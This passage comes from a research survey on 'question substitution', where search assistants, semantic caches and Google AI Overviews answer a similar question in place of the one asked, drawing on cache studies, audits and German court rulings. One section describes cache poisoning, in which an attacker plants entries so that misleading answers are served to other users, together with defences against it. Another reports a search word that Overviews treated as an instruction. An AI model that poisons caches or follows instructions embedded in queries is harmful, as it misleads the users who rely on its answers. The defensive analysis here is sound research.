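On a small subset of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Much of the gain probably came from making several attempts, because running five independent searches and taking the most confident answer reached 58.3%. All the scores on this subset are multiples of 1/60, so the two methods probably differ by a single question. HypoSearch's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer searches and page visits. With another model, Kimi-K25, it used 132.5 per question, compared with about 205 for five independent searches. Zhou and colleagues did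 not measure whether HypoSearch reduced drift.

Stopping an agent from changing direction can make an early mistake worse. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that must keep track of one item through several instructions, such as one of four calendar events named "Weekly Sync". Locking the agent onto its first choice stops it from drifting to another item, but in an example with a customer account, locking onto the wrong account led to three wrong actions. Holding on to the user's conditions, as BOUND's brief does, is therefore safer than holding on to the first item that seems to meet them.

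### Recovering from bad results

An agent that has gone off course needs to recognise that its search results are not helping. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (*DeepStress*, 2026) tested whether agents do this by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. This let them make the documents irrelevant, false or visibly untrustworthy. They tested twelve agent set-ups on 400 questions, allowing up to 100 searches per question.

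When every document was irrelevant, the agents failed in different ways. Search-R1's share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The GPT-5 models mostly abstained at low reasoning effort, but at high effort they kept searching until they reached the limit. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of cases but answered wrongly in 52.2%, even though its reasoning mentioned irrelevance in nearly 80% of the sampled steps on one set of questions and nearly all of them on the other. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models can recognise a mismatch and still answer wrongly.

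Some agents changed their queries in sensible ways. GPT-5-nano used quotation marks, which restrict a search to exact matches, in about 30% of its queries when the documents were good and about 50% when they were all irrelevant. Better queries could not help in the second case, because the simulator returned an irrelevant document every time.

The test also did not include true pages about a similar question, which would probably be much harder to recognise and reject than the irrelevant documents. A query about Debussy's orchestral music, for example, could bring up a document about the siege of Sparta. DR Tulu gave wrong answers 33.8% of the time with irrelevant documents and 59.1% of the time with relevant but false ones.

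Liang and colleagues tested recovery more directly. Their auditing system located the decisive error in a failed search and wrote instructions for continuing from there. When Kimi-K2.6 resumed its failed searches with these instructions, it corrected 17.4% of them, which raised its overall accuracy on one benchmark from 34.0% to 45.1%. Some of the corrected searches might have succeeded on a second attempt without the instructions. The auditing system also had the information that each search had failed, which an assistant answering a real user does not have.

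## Systems that reuse the answer to a stored question

When a system reuses stored answers, each answer belongs to a stored question, so anyone with access to the logs can compare that question with the user's. These comparisons provide the most direct counts of question substitution. After a failed search, by contrast, researchers often have to guess from the reply which question the assistant answered.

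### Question matching before semantic caches

FAQ Finder, a research system of the 1990s, searched lists of frequently asked questions from Usenet discussion groups. *Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System* (Burke, Hammond and colleagues, 1997) describes it as retrieving existing answers, whereas other systems tried to generate new ones. In an example from Franz, a software company, a user types "Is caffeine addictive?" and gets a choice of lists, including one on caffeine and one on tea. The system then looks for similar questions and shows their answers, with the most likely match first. Its developers later made it compare question types too, which improved the results substantially.

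Ask Jeeves, a search engine launched in 1997, showed users a few stored questions that resembled theirs and let them choose one. A visiting student who saw only "Can students borrow books in August?" on the list would at least know which question the site could answer.

*PAQ* took the same approach with 65 million question-answer pairs. Its companion program, RePAQ, finds a stored question that matches the user's and proposes the answer paired with it (*QA Is the New KR*, 2022). *PAQ* (2021) reports that when RePAQ was right, the stored question was a paraphrase of the user's in 89% of cases. In the other 11%, it was not a paraphrase, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the system matched the right question.

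In 32% of cases, none of the 50 closest pairs contained the correct answer, probably because the collection lacked a suitable question. In those cases, the closest stored questions also shared less wording with the user's question, scoring about 20 points lower on a 100-point scale. Low overlap is therefore some evidence that the collection lacks the answer, and a system could use it to decide when to abstain.

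### How a semantic cache goes wrong

A semantic cache builds its collection as people use it. If no stored question reaches the similarity threshold, the cache passes the new question to the language model and then stores the question and answer.

Reusing stored answers could save a lot of work. *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) analysed 27,000 queries from 20 regular ChatGPT users and found that 31% closely resembled an earlier query from the same person. But similar queries can also cause false hits, so reusing an answer would not have been safe for all of them.

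When a cache misses a usable answer, the language model answers as usual and the user only waits longer. A false hit is much worse, because the user gets the answer to another question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, point out that an ordinary search assistant still has a model read what the search found, whereas a cache sends the stored answer straight to the user. The cache therefore skips a step in which the model might have noticed a mismatch, though not reliably.

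Studies calculate a cache's false-hit rate in two ways. Some divide the number of false hits by all queries, including those the cache passed on to the model, while others divide it by only the queries the cache answered. If a cache answers a tenth of its queries and gets half of those wrong, its false-hit rate is 5% by the first method and 50% by the second.

### A bank's cache

In 2025, the software news site InfoQ published a case study of a semantic cache for customers' questions about financial services. In live use, the cache answered "I don't want this card anymore" with instructions for closing an investment account, a match with a similarity of 88.7%. Someone who asked for ATM locations got instructions for checking a loan balance.

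To investigate, the engineers took 100 frequently asked questions from bank websites and used ten rewordings of each, 1,000 queries in all. Some rewordings were formal, and others were slangy, misspelt or only a word or two long. The engineers tested seven embedding models in four experiments:

- In the first, the cache started empty and every model used a threshold of 0.7.
- In the second, the cache still started empty, but each model had its own threshold, between 0.7 and 0.93.
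- In the third, the cache started with the 100 original questions and their answers, plus 300 distractors, which were similar questions that did not match.
- In the fourth, the engineers also filtered out very short, vague, misspelt and ungrammatical queries.

The table shows the range of false hits across the seven models, then the results for instructor-large, which ranked best. The last column is instructor-large's false hits divided by the number of queries the cache answered.

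| Experiment | False hits, seven models (share of all queries) | instructor-large: answered from cache | False hits (share of all queries) | False hits (share of cache answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cache, threshold 0.7 | 19.3–99.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Empty cache, tuned thresholds | 13.4–27.2% | 63.7% | 14.1% | 22.1% |
| Preloaded cache | 5.8–18.3% | 79.5% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Preloaded cache with filter | 3.8–9.2% | 77.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% |

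InfoQ reports false hits as a share of all queries, including those the cache didn't answer. Its best figure is 3.8%, which means that about one in 20 answers from the cache was wrong. For the model that did best in the first experiment, false hits were 19.3% of all queries, but the cache answered only 60.8% of queries, so nearly a third of its answers were wrong.

Most of the 99% comes from the set-up, although it looks as if the similarity model could not tell any two banking questions apart. The cache was empty at the first query, so the language model answered it and the cache stored the answer. With this similarity model, every later query scored at least 0.7 against that stored question, so the cache gave the same answer 999 times. That answer was right for the nine queries that reworded the first one and wrong for the other 990.

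A false hit also stops a cache from improving, because the cache stores a new answer only after a miss. If it wrongly answers the first customer who asks about debit cards, it never obtains the right answer for the second. If 1,000 queries covered 100 different questions, a perfect cache that started empty would send 100 queries to the model and answer the other 900 itself. At a threshold of 0.7, the cache using instructor-large sent only one query to the model. InfoQ presents the overall improvement as a fall from 99% to 3.8%, but a sensible threshold gave 14.1%, so the fall from that figure is a fairer measure of what the later changes achieved.

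Preloading helped because the right question was in the cache from the start, but it also made the test easier than real use. All 1,000 queries were rewordings of the 100 stored questions, so each had a correct match. Real customers also ask questions that aren't in the cache, for which any hit is false.

The filter's effect is modest when counted in queries. For instructor-large, it removed 20 false hits per 1,000 queries, but the number of right answers from the cache rose by only one, and 19 more queries went to the language model. Sending a doubtful query to the model is sensible, but the 3.8% doesn't include any mistakes the model made. Some of these queries had no clear answer. One rewording of a question about cancelling a payment through Zelle, an American money-transfer service, was "I need to stop something I did". A wrong match there is a bad guess at an ambiguous question rather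 than a failure to account for a condition the customer stated.

The clearest cases of question substitution are among the errors that the engineers could not easily remove. The system gave a high similarity score to "How do I buy stocks after hours?" and the general question "How do I buy stocks", although trading after the market closes needs different handling. It confused credit cards with debit cards. It also matched "Can I skip my loan payment this month" with "What happens if I miss a loan payment", so a customer who asked whether they could skip a payment would be told the consequences of missing one. InfoQ attributes the "after hours" error to an embedding that averages out such details, much as one would expect from the superposition argument.

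### False hits in other collections

Several research teams have counted false hits in GPTCache, a popular open-source semantic cache, or in similar systems. Rasool, Barnett and colleagues (*LLMs for Test Input Generation for Semantic Caches*, 2024) had a language model write variations of 52 questions that students might ask about their assignments, for a total of 2,266. They tested three ways of matching questions, two of which used a second model to score each match. Zou, Liu and colleagues (*InstCache*, 2024) used English queries from WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and had another language model judge whether the two questions in each match would have similar answers. Zhang and colleagues replayed prompts from existing benchmarks, which sort prompts into groups that can share an answer.

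| Study | Queries | Similarity threshold | False hits (share of cache answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasool and colleagues | Students' questions, mostly generated | 0.9 | 20%, 22% and 42% |
| Zou and colleagues | Conversations with ChatGPT | 0.9 | 29.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Conversations with ChatGPT | 0.95 | 33.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts from a chatbot comparison site | 0.9 | 84.2% |
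| Zhang and colleagues | Search queries | 0.9 | 85.8% |

These shares are much higher than the bank's 4.9%, partly because the bank's final test guaranteed a correct match for every query. They also differ from one another for reasons unrelated to the questions. Zhang and colleagues used an embedding model called e5, and the bank found that a model of that name scored almost every pair of questions above 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 is strict for some models but lenient for e5, so studies can't use it as a common standard.

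The labels are imperfect too. When Rasool and colleagues checked 100 of their generated variations by hand, 20 did not fit the original answer. Zou and colleagues' judge model rejected some pairs that a person might accept, such as "how to create blog post" and a request for help in creating a blog site. For *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) had people check the labels of public caching benchmarks without knowing which system had produced a match. The labels were noisy for highly similar questions, and the error rates based on them were too high. The 84% and 86% figures may well be overstated for the same reason.

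Many of the matches are still plainly wrong. In WildChat, GPTCache matched a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness with one about Hugh Everett's, and "how large does a planet have to be to be considered a planet?" with "how big is the earth?". In the student data, "Do I have to reference in my Assignment 2?" retrieved the answer to a question about how many university references to use, although the student was asking whether references were required at all.

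When Zou and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 on WildChat, false hits fell only from 6.6% to 5.9% of all queries, while correct hits fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. As a result, a larger share of the reused answers was wrong. We would expect this if many near-misses share almost all their words and real paraphrases share fewer.

### The same words in a different conversation

Two questions can have the same wording and still need different answers. In an example from *MeanCache*, a user asks for code that draws a line and then types "Change the color to red". Later the user asks for a circle and again types "Change the color to red". A cache that matches only the latest message will return the code for the red line.

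Gill and colleagues built MeanCache to store the earlier messages with each follow-up question. When it finds a stored question similar to a new one, it also compares the two conversations, and it reuses the answer only if the questions and the conversations are both similar enough. They tested this with questions that GPT-4 wrote. Of 100 questions that had no correct match in the cache, GPTCache wrongly returned a stored answer to 54, and MeanCache did so for three.

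The conversation check accounts for only part of the difference. MeanCache also used a specially trained embedding model and a threshold of 0.83, compared with GPTCache's 0.7. A second test, with standalone questions, gives a rough measure of how much those changes contributed. Of 700 new questions, GPTCache wrongly answered 233 and MeanCache 89, a reduction of 62%. The reduction for follow-ups was 94%, so the conversation check probably helped a good deal. Still, 28% of MeanCache's cached answers to standalone questions were wrong, which is a serious problem.

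The check also relies on cosine similarity. Suppose one student asks about students' library cards and then types "Can they borrow books in August?" Another asks about visiting students' library cards and then types the same question. The two conversations differ by only one word, so the second student could easily get the first student's answer.

InstCache replies from its cache only when a user's question is identical to a stored one. One language model predicts questions that people are likely to ask, and another answers them in advance. On WildChat, the cache answered 8.2% of queries, compared with 3.6% for a cache that could reuse only questions people had already asked. The test used only the first message of each conversation, so no question depended on earlier messages. The paper warns against using such a cache for questions whose answers change quickly. For example, a stored answer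 to "Is the library open today?" may be wrong the next day.

### Storing something other than the answer

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCache, a cache that stores short programs that write answers. It is for software agents that receive many requests of the same form, such as "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon" and "buy a USB-C cable from Amazon". An ordinary semantic cache may treat these as the same request and order batteries twice. GenCache groups similar requests and has a language model write a program that picks out the part that changes and inserts it into the response. A second model checks the program against past examples before the cache uses it.

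The team tested GenCache and GPTCache on 10,000 shopping requests that differed in the item and the price limit. GPTCache, with a threshold of 0.95, answered 91% of them from its store, and all of those answers were wrong because no two requests needed the same answer. GenCache answered 98% from its programs, and 2% of those answers were wrong. When the wording varied as well, it answered 84% from its programs, and 8% of those answers were wrong. For a request like "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", a program could give the item as "it in black".

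Chakraborty and colleagues say that GenCache suits free-form conversation less well. It works when the correct response follows from the words of the request, as a search for batteries follows from a request for batteries. But whether visiting students may borrow books depends on the library's rules, not on the wording of the question. A program built from examples of groups that may borrow might insert the new group and reply "Yes, visiting students may borrow books in August". This error would be harder to catch than the usual false hit, because the reply repeats the user's condition.

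Saha, Saha and Malik (2025), in *QuIM-RAG*, use stored questions only to find the right text. They built an assistant for the website of North Dakota State University in four steps:

1. They cut the pages into 731 passages.
2. A language model wrote questions that each passage answers, 22,609 in all, and two researchers reviewed them.
3. When a user asks something, the system finds the three closest stored questions and retrieves their passages.
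4. A language model reads those passages with the user's own question and writes the answer, or abstains if the passages don't fit.

Unlike a semantic cache, QuIM-RAG has a chance to detect a mismatch in its last step. In one example, where a user wanted the contact details of the university's careers centre, an ordinary search assistant gave those of an assistant director, while QuIM-RAG gave the centre's phone number and addresses.

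On the same prepared data, QuIM-RAG scored 0.99 for the relevance of its answers and the ordinary assistant scored 0.82. To compute this score, a language model generates questions that the answer would fit, and software measures their cosine similarity to the user's question. The measure seems well suited to detecting question substitution, except when the substituted question is very similar to the one asked. For example, from the answer "Yes, students can borrow books in August", the model would generate the general library question, which scored 0.87 against the visiting student's question even with the simple word-counting embedding. QuIM-RAG could therefore have answered some substituted questions and still earned a high average, and Saha and colleagues did not count how often it matched the wrong question.

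### Checking a match before using it

A cache can also keep its stored answers but examine each match more closely. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for company data that uses similarity only to pick candidates, then runs several checks, starting with the one that takes the least computation. The test had 54 paraphrases that the cache should answer and 146 queries that it should not, most of which involved a different person or thing, a different aim, or a negation. The cache answered 47 of the paraphrases and made no false hits. Similarity alone would have accepted all 146 at the same threshold.

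The result is encouraging, but the test was small and built around expected kinds of error. Even if the 146 queries had been unrelated to one another, a perfect score would be compatible with a true false-hit rate of about 2%. They were variations on only 38 handwritten examples, so the uncertainty is greater.

Careful checking takes time, and caches exist mainly to save time. When Zhang and colleagues tried a language model as the checker, it took 4.4 seconds per match. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) proposes a system called Krites to avoid this delay. A language model checks borderline matches in the background, and the cache uses the approved ones for later requests. Xin and Abouelseoud note that the evaluation of Krites assumed a checker that was always right.

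Xin and Abouelseoud tested a small, fast checker that must approve each borderline match before the cache answers. A perfect checker would have raised the share of queries the cache answered by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. They call their result "a weak Go". Larger off-the-shelf rerankers could not replace a checker trained for the task.

Other systems let the operator set an error budget, the largest share of wrong answers that the cache may give. vCache, the first semantic cache with such a budget, learns a separate rule for each stored question, so it needs evidence about every one. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) criticises caches in which an entry needs four labelled examples of its own before its answer can be reused. It proposes pooling the evidence from all questions to adjust a common threshold. The labels come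 from cache misses, when the language model writes a new answer anyway. A budget limits the average error, but it doesn't spread the errors evenly. A visiting student is more likely than an ordinary student to be among the 2% or 5% who get a wrong answer, because most people who ask about borrowing don't have the condition that changes the answer.

### Planted answers

Attackers can also cause false hits deliberately. If many people share a cache, an attacker can submit a question that the embedding model places close to a common one but that leads the language model to write a misleading answer. The cache stores that answer and may then return it to others who ask the common question. Researchers call this cache poisoning. Two defences against it from 2026 are also informative about accidental false hits.

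The defence by Zhang and colleagues checks the stored question for extra text. It deletes parts of that question and measures whether the rest is more similar to the new one. The cache rejects the match if a deletion increases the similarity and the deleted text seems to have influenced the stored answer. With settings meant to reject 5% of valid matches, the defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries, depending on the kind of attack, and added less than a millisecond per match.

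It works less well against ordinary false hits. It removed roughly a third of the invalid matches on the prompts from the chatbot comparison site, but only about 3% on the search queries. The library example suggests why. If the stored question is about visiting students and the new one is about students in general, deleting "visiting" makes the two identical, which the defence can detect. If the stored question is the general one, as in the original example, the extra word is in the user's question, so the defence has nothing to delete and lets the match through.

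*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares answers as well as questions. When the cache finds a similar question, a language model writes the first 20 or so tokens of a new answer, and the cache uses the stored answer only if it begins in a similar way. In the main tests, this reduced the rate of successful matches with planted entries from 79–95% to at most 4%, while the cache still answered 85–93% of harmless paraphrases. The mathematical guarantee covers only planted answers that differ clearly in meaning from the correct one. When Zhang and colleagues tested LaCache on more natural-sounding planted questions, it blocked fewer than 40% of them, partly because a wrong answer can be worded much like the right one. For example, "Visiting students may borrow books in August" and "Visiting students may not borrow books in August" differ by one word, so comparing answers by similarity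 can fail in the same way as comparing questions.

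## Audits and incident reports from public search assistants

People studying Google from outside can see much less of its system than the operator of a semantic cache can see of its own. They can see the search, the reply and the pages it cites, but not the queries Google ran to produce the reply or the passages it gave its model. Two audits have nevertheless checked thousands of AI Overviews, and courts and journalists have documented a few errors in more detail.

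### How often the cited pages support an overview

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, carried out the larger audit in four steps:

1. For 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected searches that were trending in the United States and ran each one in a fresh browser with no search history.
2. Whenever an overview appeared, they saved it and downloaded the text of the pages it cited.
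3. A language model split each overview into separate factual claims and reworded them so that each made sense on its own.
4. The same model compared every claim with the cited pages and labelled how well they supported it.

Google displayed an overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "who". Of the 35 searches that began with "can", 34 got an overview, so the library question might well get one too. The team was able to check 98,020 claims:

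| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

The last three labels apply to 11.0% of the claims. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its sources the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another listed AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. Earlier audits of other assistants found much worse results. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from their sources, though the methods differed.

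The team concedes that part of the 11.0% comes from the audit's method. They did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so they counted a claim as unsupported if only pages on those sites supported it. About 60% of the omitted and incorrect claims came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the missing pages supported all those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, because the median overview cites eight pages, and one YouTube link among them is unlikely to support every claim that the other pages don't.

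Live information also caused claims to fail the check. An overview may give the current temperature correctly, but the weather page it cites can change before the crawler reads it hours or days later. Only 48% of the claims in the "Climate" category passed, mainly because most of the searches there were about the weather. Searches about school closures had the same problem.

Two people checked samples of the model's work and disagreed with two of 100 labels, both of which were too lenient. The model was less accurate at splitting the overviews into claims, missing 273 facts in 100 overviews, or about one in six. The missed facts could be better or worse supported than the rest. The 11.0% is more likely to be too high than too low for these searches.

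Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not reflect less common searches. All of it was trending, and more than half was about sport. When many people are asking about something, many websites have usually just written about it, so there is probably a page that answers their exact question. A question about visiting students at one particular library is much more likely to have only a near match, so question substitution probably happens most in less common searches.

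### How often the answers are correct

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the accuracy of Google's AI overviews at the request of The New York Times. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, describes two rounds of 4,326 searches, in October 2025 and February 2026. Between the rounds, Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions.

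The last row of this table follows from the other two:

| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The answers improved, but the links became less useful for checking them. In February, the linked pages fully supported a correct answer less than half the time.

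Oumi's 56% and the 11.0% from the other audit are not directly comparable, because Oumi judged whole answers and Xu and colleagues judged single claims. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate per claim affects many overviews. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, and the other 58.1% had at least one claim that failed. This is close to Oumi's 56% partly by coincidence, because Oumi used different questions and counted only correct answers.

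Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Both points are fair. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the test is harder than everyday searching. Oumi also used a language model to mark the answers. In addition, the same search can produce a correct answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. The improvement between the two rounds is more reliable than either accuracy figure, because these problems affected both rounds.

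The newspaper's article also estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate seems to come from applying the error rate to all of Google's searches, more than five trillion a year. If an overview appears for only 13.7% of searches, as in the other audit, the same calculation gives about seven million wrong answers an hour. Even the lower figure assumes that overviews are wrong as often for everyday searches as for the questions in a deliberately difficult test.

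### Why a supported claim can answer the wrong question

Accuracy figures give an upper limit for question substitution, because a substituted answer should count as an error. In February, at most about 9% of Oumi's searches ended in substitution, assuming the test and marking were correct. The true share must be lower, since the 9% includes other kinds of error. To find it, someone would have to read the wrong answers and work out which question each one fits, as Paranjape and colleagues did with a simpler search system.

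Support rates don't put a ceiling on how often assistants answer a similar question instead of the one asked. Xu and colleagues' model checked each claim against the cited pages without receiving the user's search. If a visiting student got the general reply "Yes, students can borrow books in August", the model would find that sentence on the library's page and label the claim "clear".

The model's label would be harder to predict if the reply were "Yes, visiting students can borrow books in August". The model could label the claim "omitted" because the page does not mention visiting students. But it could also treat a rule about students in general as support in "broader or less specific terms" and label the claim "vague", which counts as supported.

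One of the audit's examples shows how this can happen. An overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony. None of its sources gave an end time for 2026, but one gave 10:30 p.m. for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's usual length as about three and a half hours. The estimate was sensible, but the overview presented it as the schedule. The model labelled the claim "vague", so an end time from the wrong year helped it pass.

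Some substitutions are therefore probably among the 11.0% of claims that failed, while others are among the 89.0% that passed. An assistant could raise its support rate by dropping the user's conditions. "Students can borrow books in August" has better support than "Visiting students can borrow books in August", but it is a less honest reply to a visiting student because it hides the weaker evidence about visiting students.

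Including the user's search in the check would help mainly when the search states a question. About 64% of the overviews responded to searches that did not begin with a question word. Some searches about school closures were only a place name, such as "marion county" or "bridgeport". Nobody can tell which question the person had in mind from a search like that, so the reply can't be checked for question substitution.

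Health had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%. This suggests that few medical claims were invented, but it is weak evidence that the advice fitted the patient. If a user asks about a dose for a child and the assistant gives the dose for adults, a page can still support every sentence of the answer.

### A doctor with another man's conviction

The clearest public case of question substitution involves a German doctor. In August 2026, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode displayed for a search of his name and "Freistellung" (release from one's duties). According to the reply, his employer had suspended him, a court had convicted him of a crime, and he had been through several employment cases. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that all of this concerned a different former professor.

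The doctor had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until that summer. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the facts in the assistant's reply about him were apparently about another man, also a former senior employee of the hospital. The reply linked to newspaper articles as its sources, but none of them named the doctor.

The question was whether the doctor's employer had suspended him. The reply answered a question about a colleague instead, using the doctor's name. The doctor was never suspended, so the best available match was a page about someone similar. If the newspapers had left out the convicted man's name, as German newspapers often do, nothing in the articles would have contradicted the name in the search, and the model would have had to detect that the articles did not identify the doctor.

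This explanation is plausible but unproven. Google has the queries and passages that its system used, and without them we can't tell whether the main mistake happened in the search or in the reading. The error itself is much better established, because the doctor gave a sworn statement and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. Later searches with additional words produced similar texts, so the problem was not limited to one reply.

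The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the problem, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either. On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen issued an interim injunction (a fast provisional order) banning three versions of the text.

The judges thought Google could easily have checked the complaint by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they believed would have found the statements false. That may be true, since a complaint identifies the mistake. It is less certain that the model would have detected the error without the complaint or, given Wang and colleagues' results, that detecting it would have been enough.

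### A publisher and another company's invoices

A second German case partly involves question substitution. In January 2026, someone searched for Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The search was not phrased as a question, but the overview began with "Yes". It then described dubious business practices, unwanted subscriptions and frequent name changes, and linked the shop to other companies.

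The publisher replied that it had no connection with those companies and that the overview had confused their conduct with the publisher's. Munich's regional court largely accepted this (LG München I, 2026). One overview mentioned unexpected invoices after phone calls that customers could not remember. The judges traced this to a law firm's article that the overview cited but that was not about the publisher. Google had therefore answered a question about the publisher with a warning about a different business.

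Other parts of the overview could have come from pages about the right company. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about the publisher's service and its handling of subscriptions and orders. The judges found nothing in them about customers subscribing unknowingly, but accepted that some of the other accusations might have come from individual reviews. They also refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a debt-collection firm, because the publisher had not shown that it was false. The overview therefore probably mixed complaints about the publisher with warnings about someone else, which is harder to recognise than a complete mix-up.

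The evidence is weaker than it would be after a full trial because this was another interim injunction. The court relied on a sworn statement that the companies were unconnected. Google offered no substantial evidence against the statement, so the court treated the connection as false for the purposes of the case.

The error was fairly persistent, though. The publisher presented overviews from 20 January, 26 January and 10 February. The wording changed, but the later overviews still made similar accusations against the publisher. Both January overviews cited the law firm's article, so the error more likely came from repeated use of an unsuitable source than from random variation.

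By the time of the judgment, the same search produced different overviews, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company that appeared "in a similar context". This suggests the assistant could express the distinction once it had the right information or instructions. It is unclear whether Google made a correction or the web pages changed.

The judges doubted that an ordinary search would have listed the law firm's article, or at least that it would have listed it first. That is a guess, but it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that, on average, about 30% of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Someone who checks an overview against those results may therefore never see the page that caused a mistake.

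### What the courts tested

Lawyers were interested in the Munich case mainly because of who the court held responsible for the error. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual. German courts usually treat a search engine as a guide to other people's pages, which limits its responsibility for their content. The Munich judges held that an overview is Google's own content, because it presents the results in its own words and can contain statements that appear on none of the linked pages.

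Google argued that users could follow the links and check the overview. The judges replied that the overview was complete and understandable on its own, so users had no particular reason to check it. They added that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, essentially the check that Xu and colleagues automated. That check would probably have worked here, because the overview repeated the publisher's name, which did not appear in the cited article.

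Google later said its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That is a poor defence for this kind of error, because the warning about invoices did appear on the web but concerned another company.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, uses the word "hallucinations" for the statements missing from the sources. The word is common in such reports and makes question substitution hard to find in them, because it covers both details that a model made up and real details that it attached to the wrong company, although the two errors have different causes.

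In a Berlin case from the same summer, a perfume maker objected when Google's AI overview named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. One of the searches was a request for scent twins, and the replies largely matched the ordinary search results. The court rejected the company's trademark claim. The dispute did not involve question substitution or, apparently, any other error.

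SKW Schwarz concludes that a provider is more likely to be liable the further a reply moves beyond its sources. This distinction is sensible for cases about reputation, but like a support rate, it misses replies that stay close to a source while answering a different question, such as the general "Yes" to a visiting student, which closely follows the library's page.

### Smaller errors in news reports

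News reports contain many more examples, most of which are not question substitution. These come from the coverage of Oumi's audit, although the last two were not part of the audit itself:

| Question or search | Google's reply | What was wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina? | The Neuse River | The correct answer was the Little River | Possible substitution |
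| In what year did Yo-Yo Ma enter the Classical Music Hall of Fame? | There is no record of his induction | The cited website listed him | Something else |
| When did Bob Marley's home become a museum? | 1987 | The museum opened in 1986, and one source gave both years | Something else |
| When did Hulk Hogan die? | There are no credible reports that he is dead | An article about his death appeared below the reply | Something else |
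| Who are the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists? | A list with one particular journalist in first place | The journalist had invented the contest on his own website | Something else |

The river question is the only plausible candidate for substitution. The Decoder reports that Google found the right tourism website but misread it. If the website mentions both rivers, the model may have ignored the word "west" and answered a question about rivers near Goldsboro. It may also have taken the word into account but assigned the wrong direction to the Neuse. Both explanations fit the wrong answer, so the evidence supports only a possible substitution.

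In the Marley case, the assistant answered the right question from poor sources: a Facebook post with no opening date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. The hot-dog reply also relied on a bad source, which a BBC podcast host had planted to see whether Google would repeat it.

The replies about Yo-Yo Ma and Hulk Hogan show a different problem. The evidence was there in both cases, although the replies look like careful refusals to go beyond it. An assistant can avoid some substituted answers by saying that it found nothing, but it can also say this when it is false. Users will probably notice the error if they have just read a headline about Hogan's death, but they may miss it when they ask about someone less famous.

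### A query mistaken for a command

In May 2026, when people searched for the word "ignore" to get its definition, Google's AI Overviews treated the word as an instruction. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reports that Google's head of search confirmed the fault. Searches for "remember" caused similar confusion.

A related problem appeared in June. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" to find out what the phrase implies. The overview replied that "the feeling is mutual". Mehta got similar replies when repeating the search. Other affectionate phrases produced both friendly remarks and ordinary explanations, and general phrases led to friendly remarks more often than specific sayings.

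In these replies, the assistant misjudged what kind of message it had received, which can happen without a misleading page. The replies did not fit what the users wanted, but they are not question substitution as defined here, because the assistant did not answer a similar question about the word "ignore" or the phrase "you mean a lot to me". The June search was also ambiguous, since a person who types that phrase into a box that leads to a chatbot could be looking for a definition, a song or a conversation.

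These errors are also much easier to notice than question substitution, because a user who asks for a definition and gets a declaration of affection knows immediately that something went wrong.

### Which errors become public

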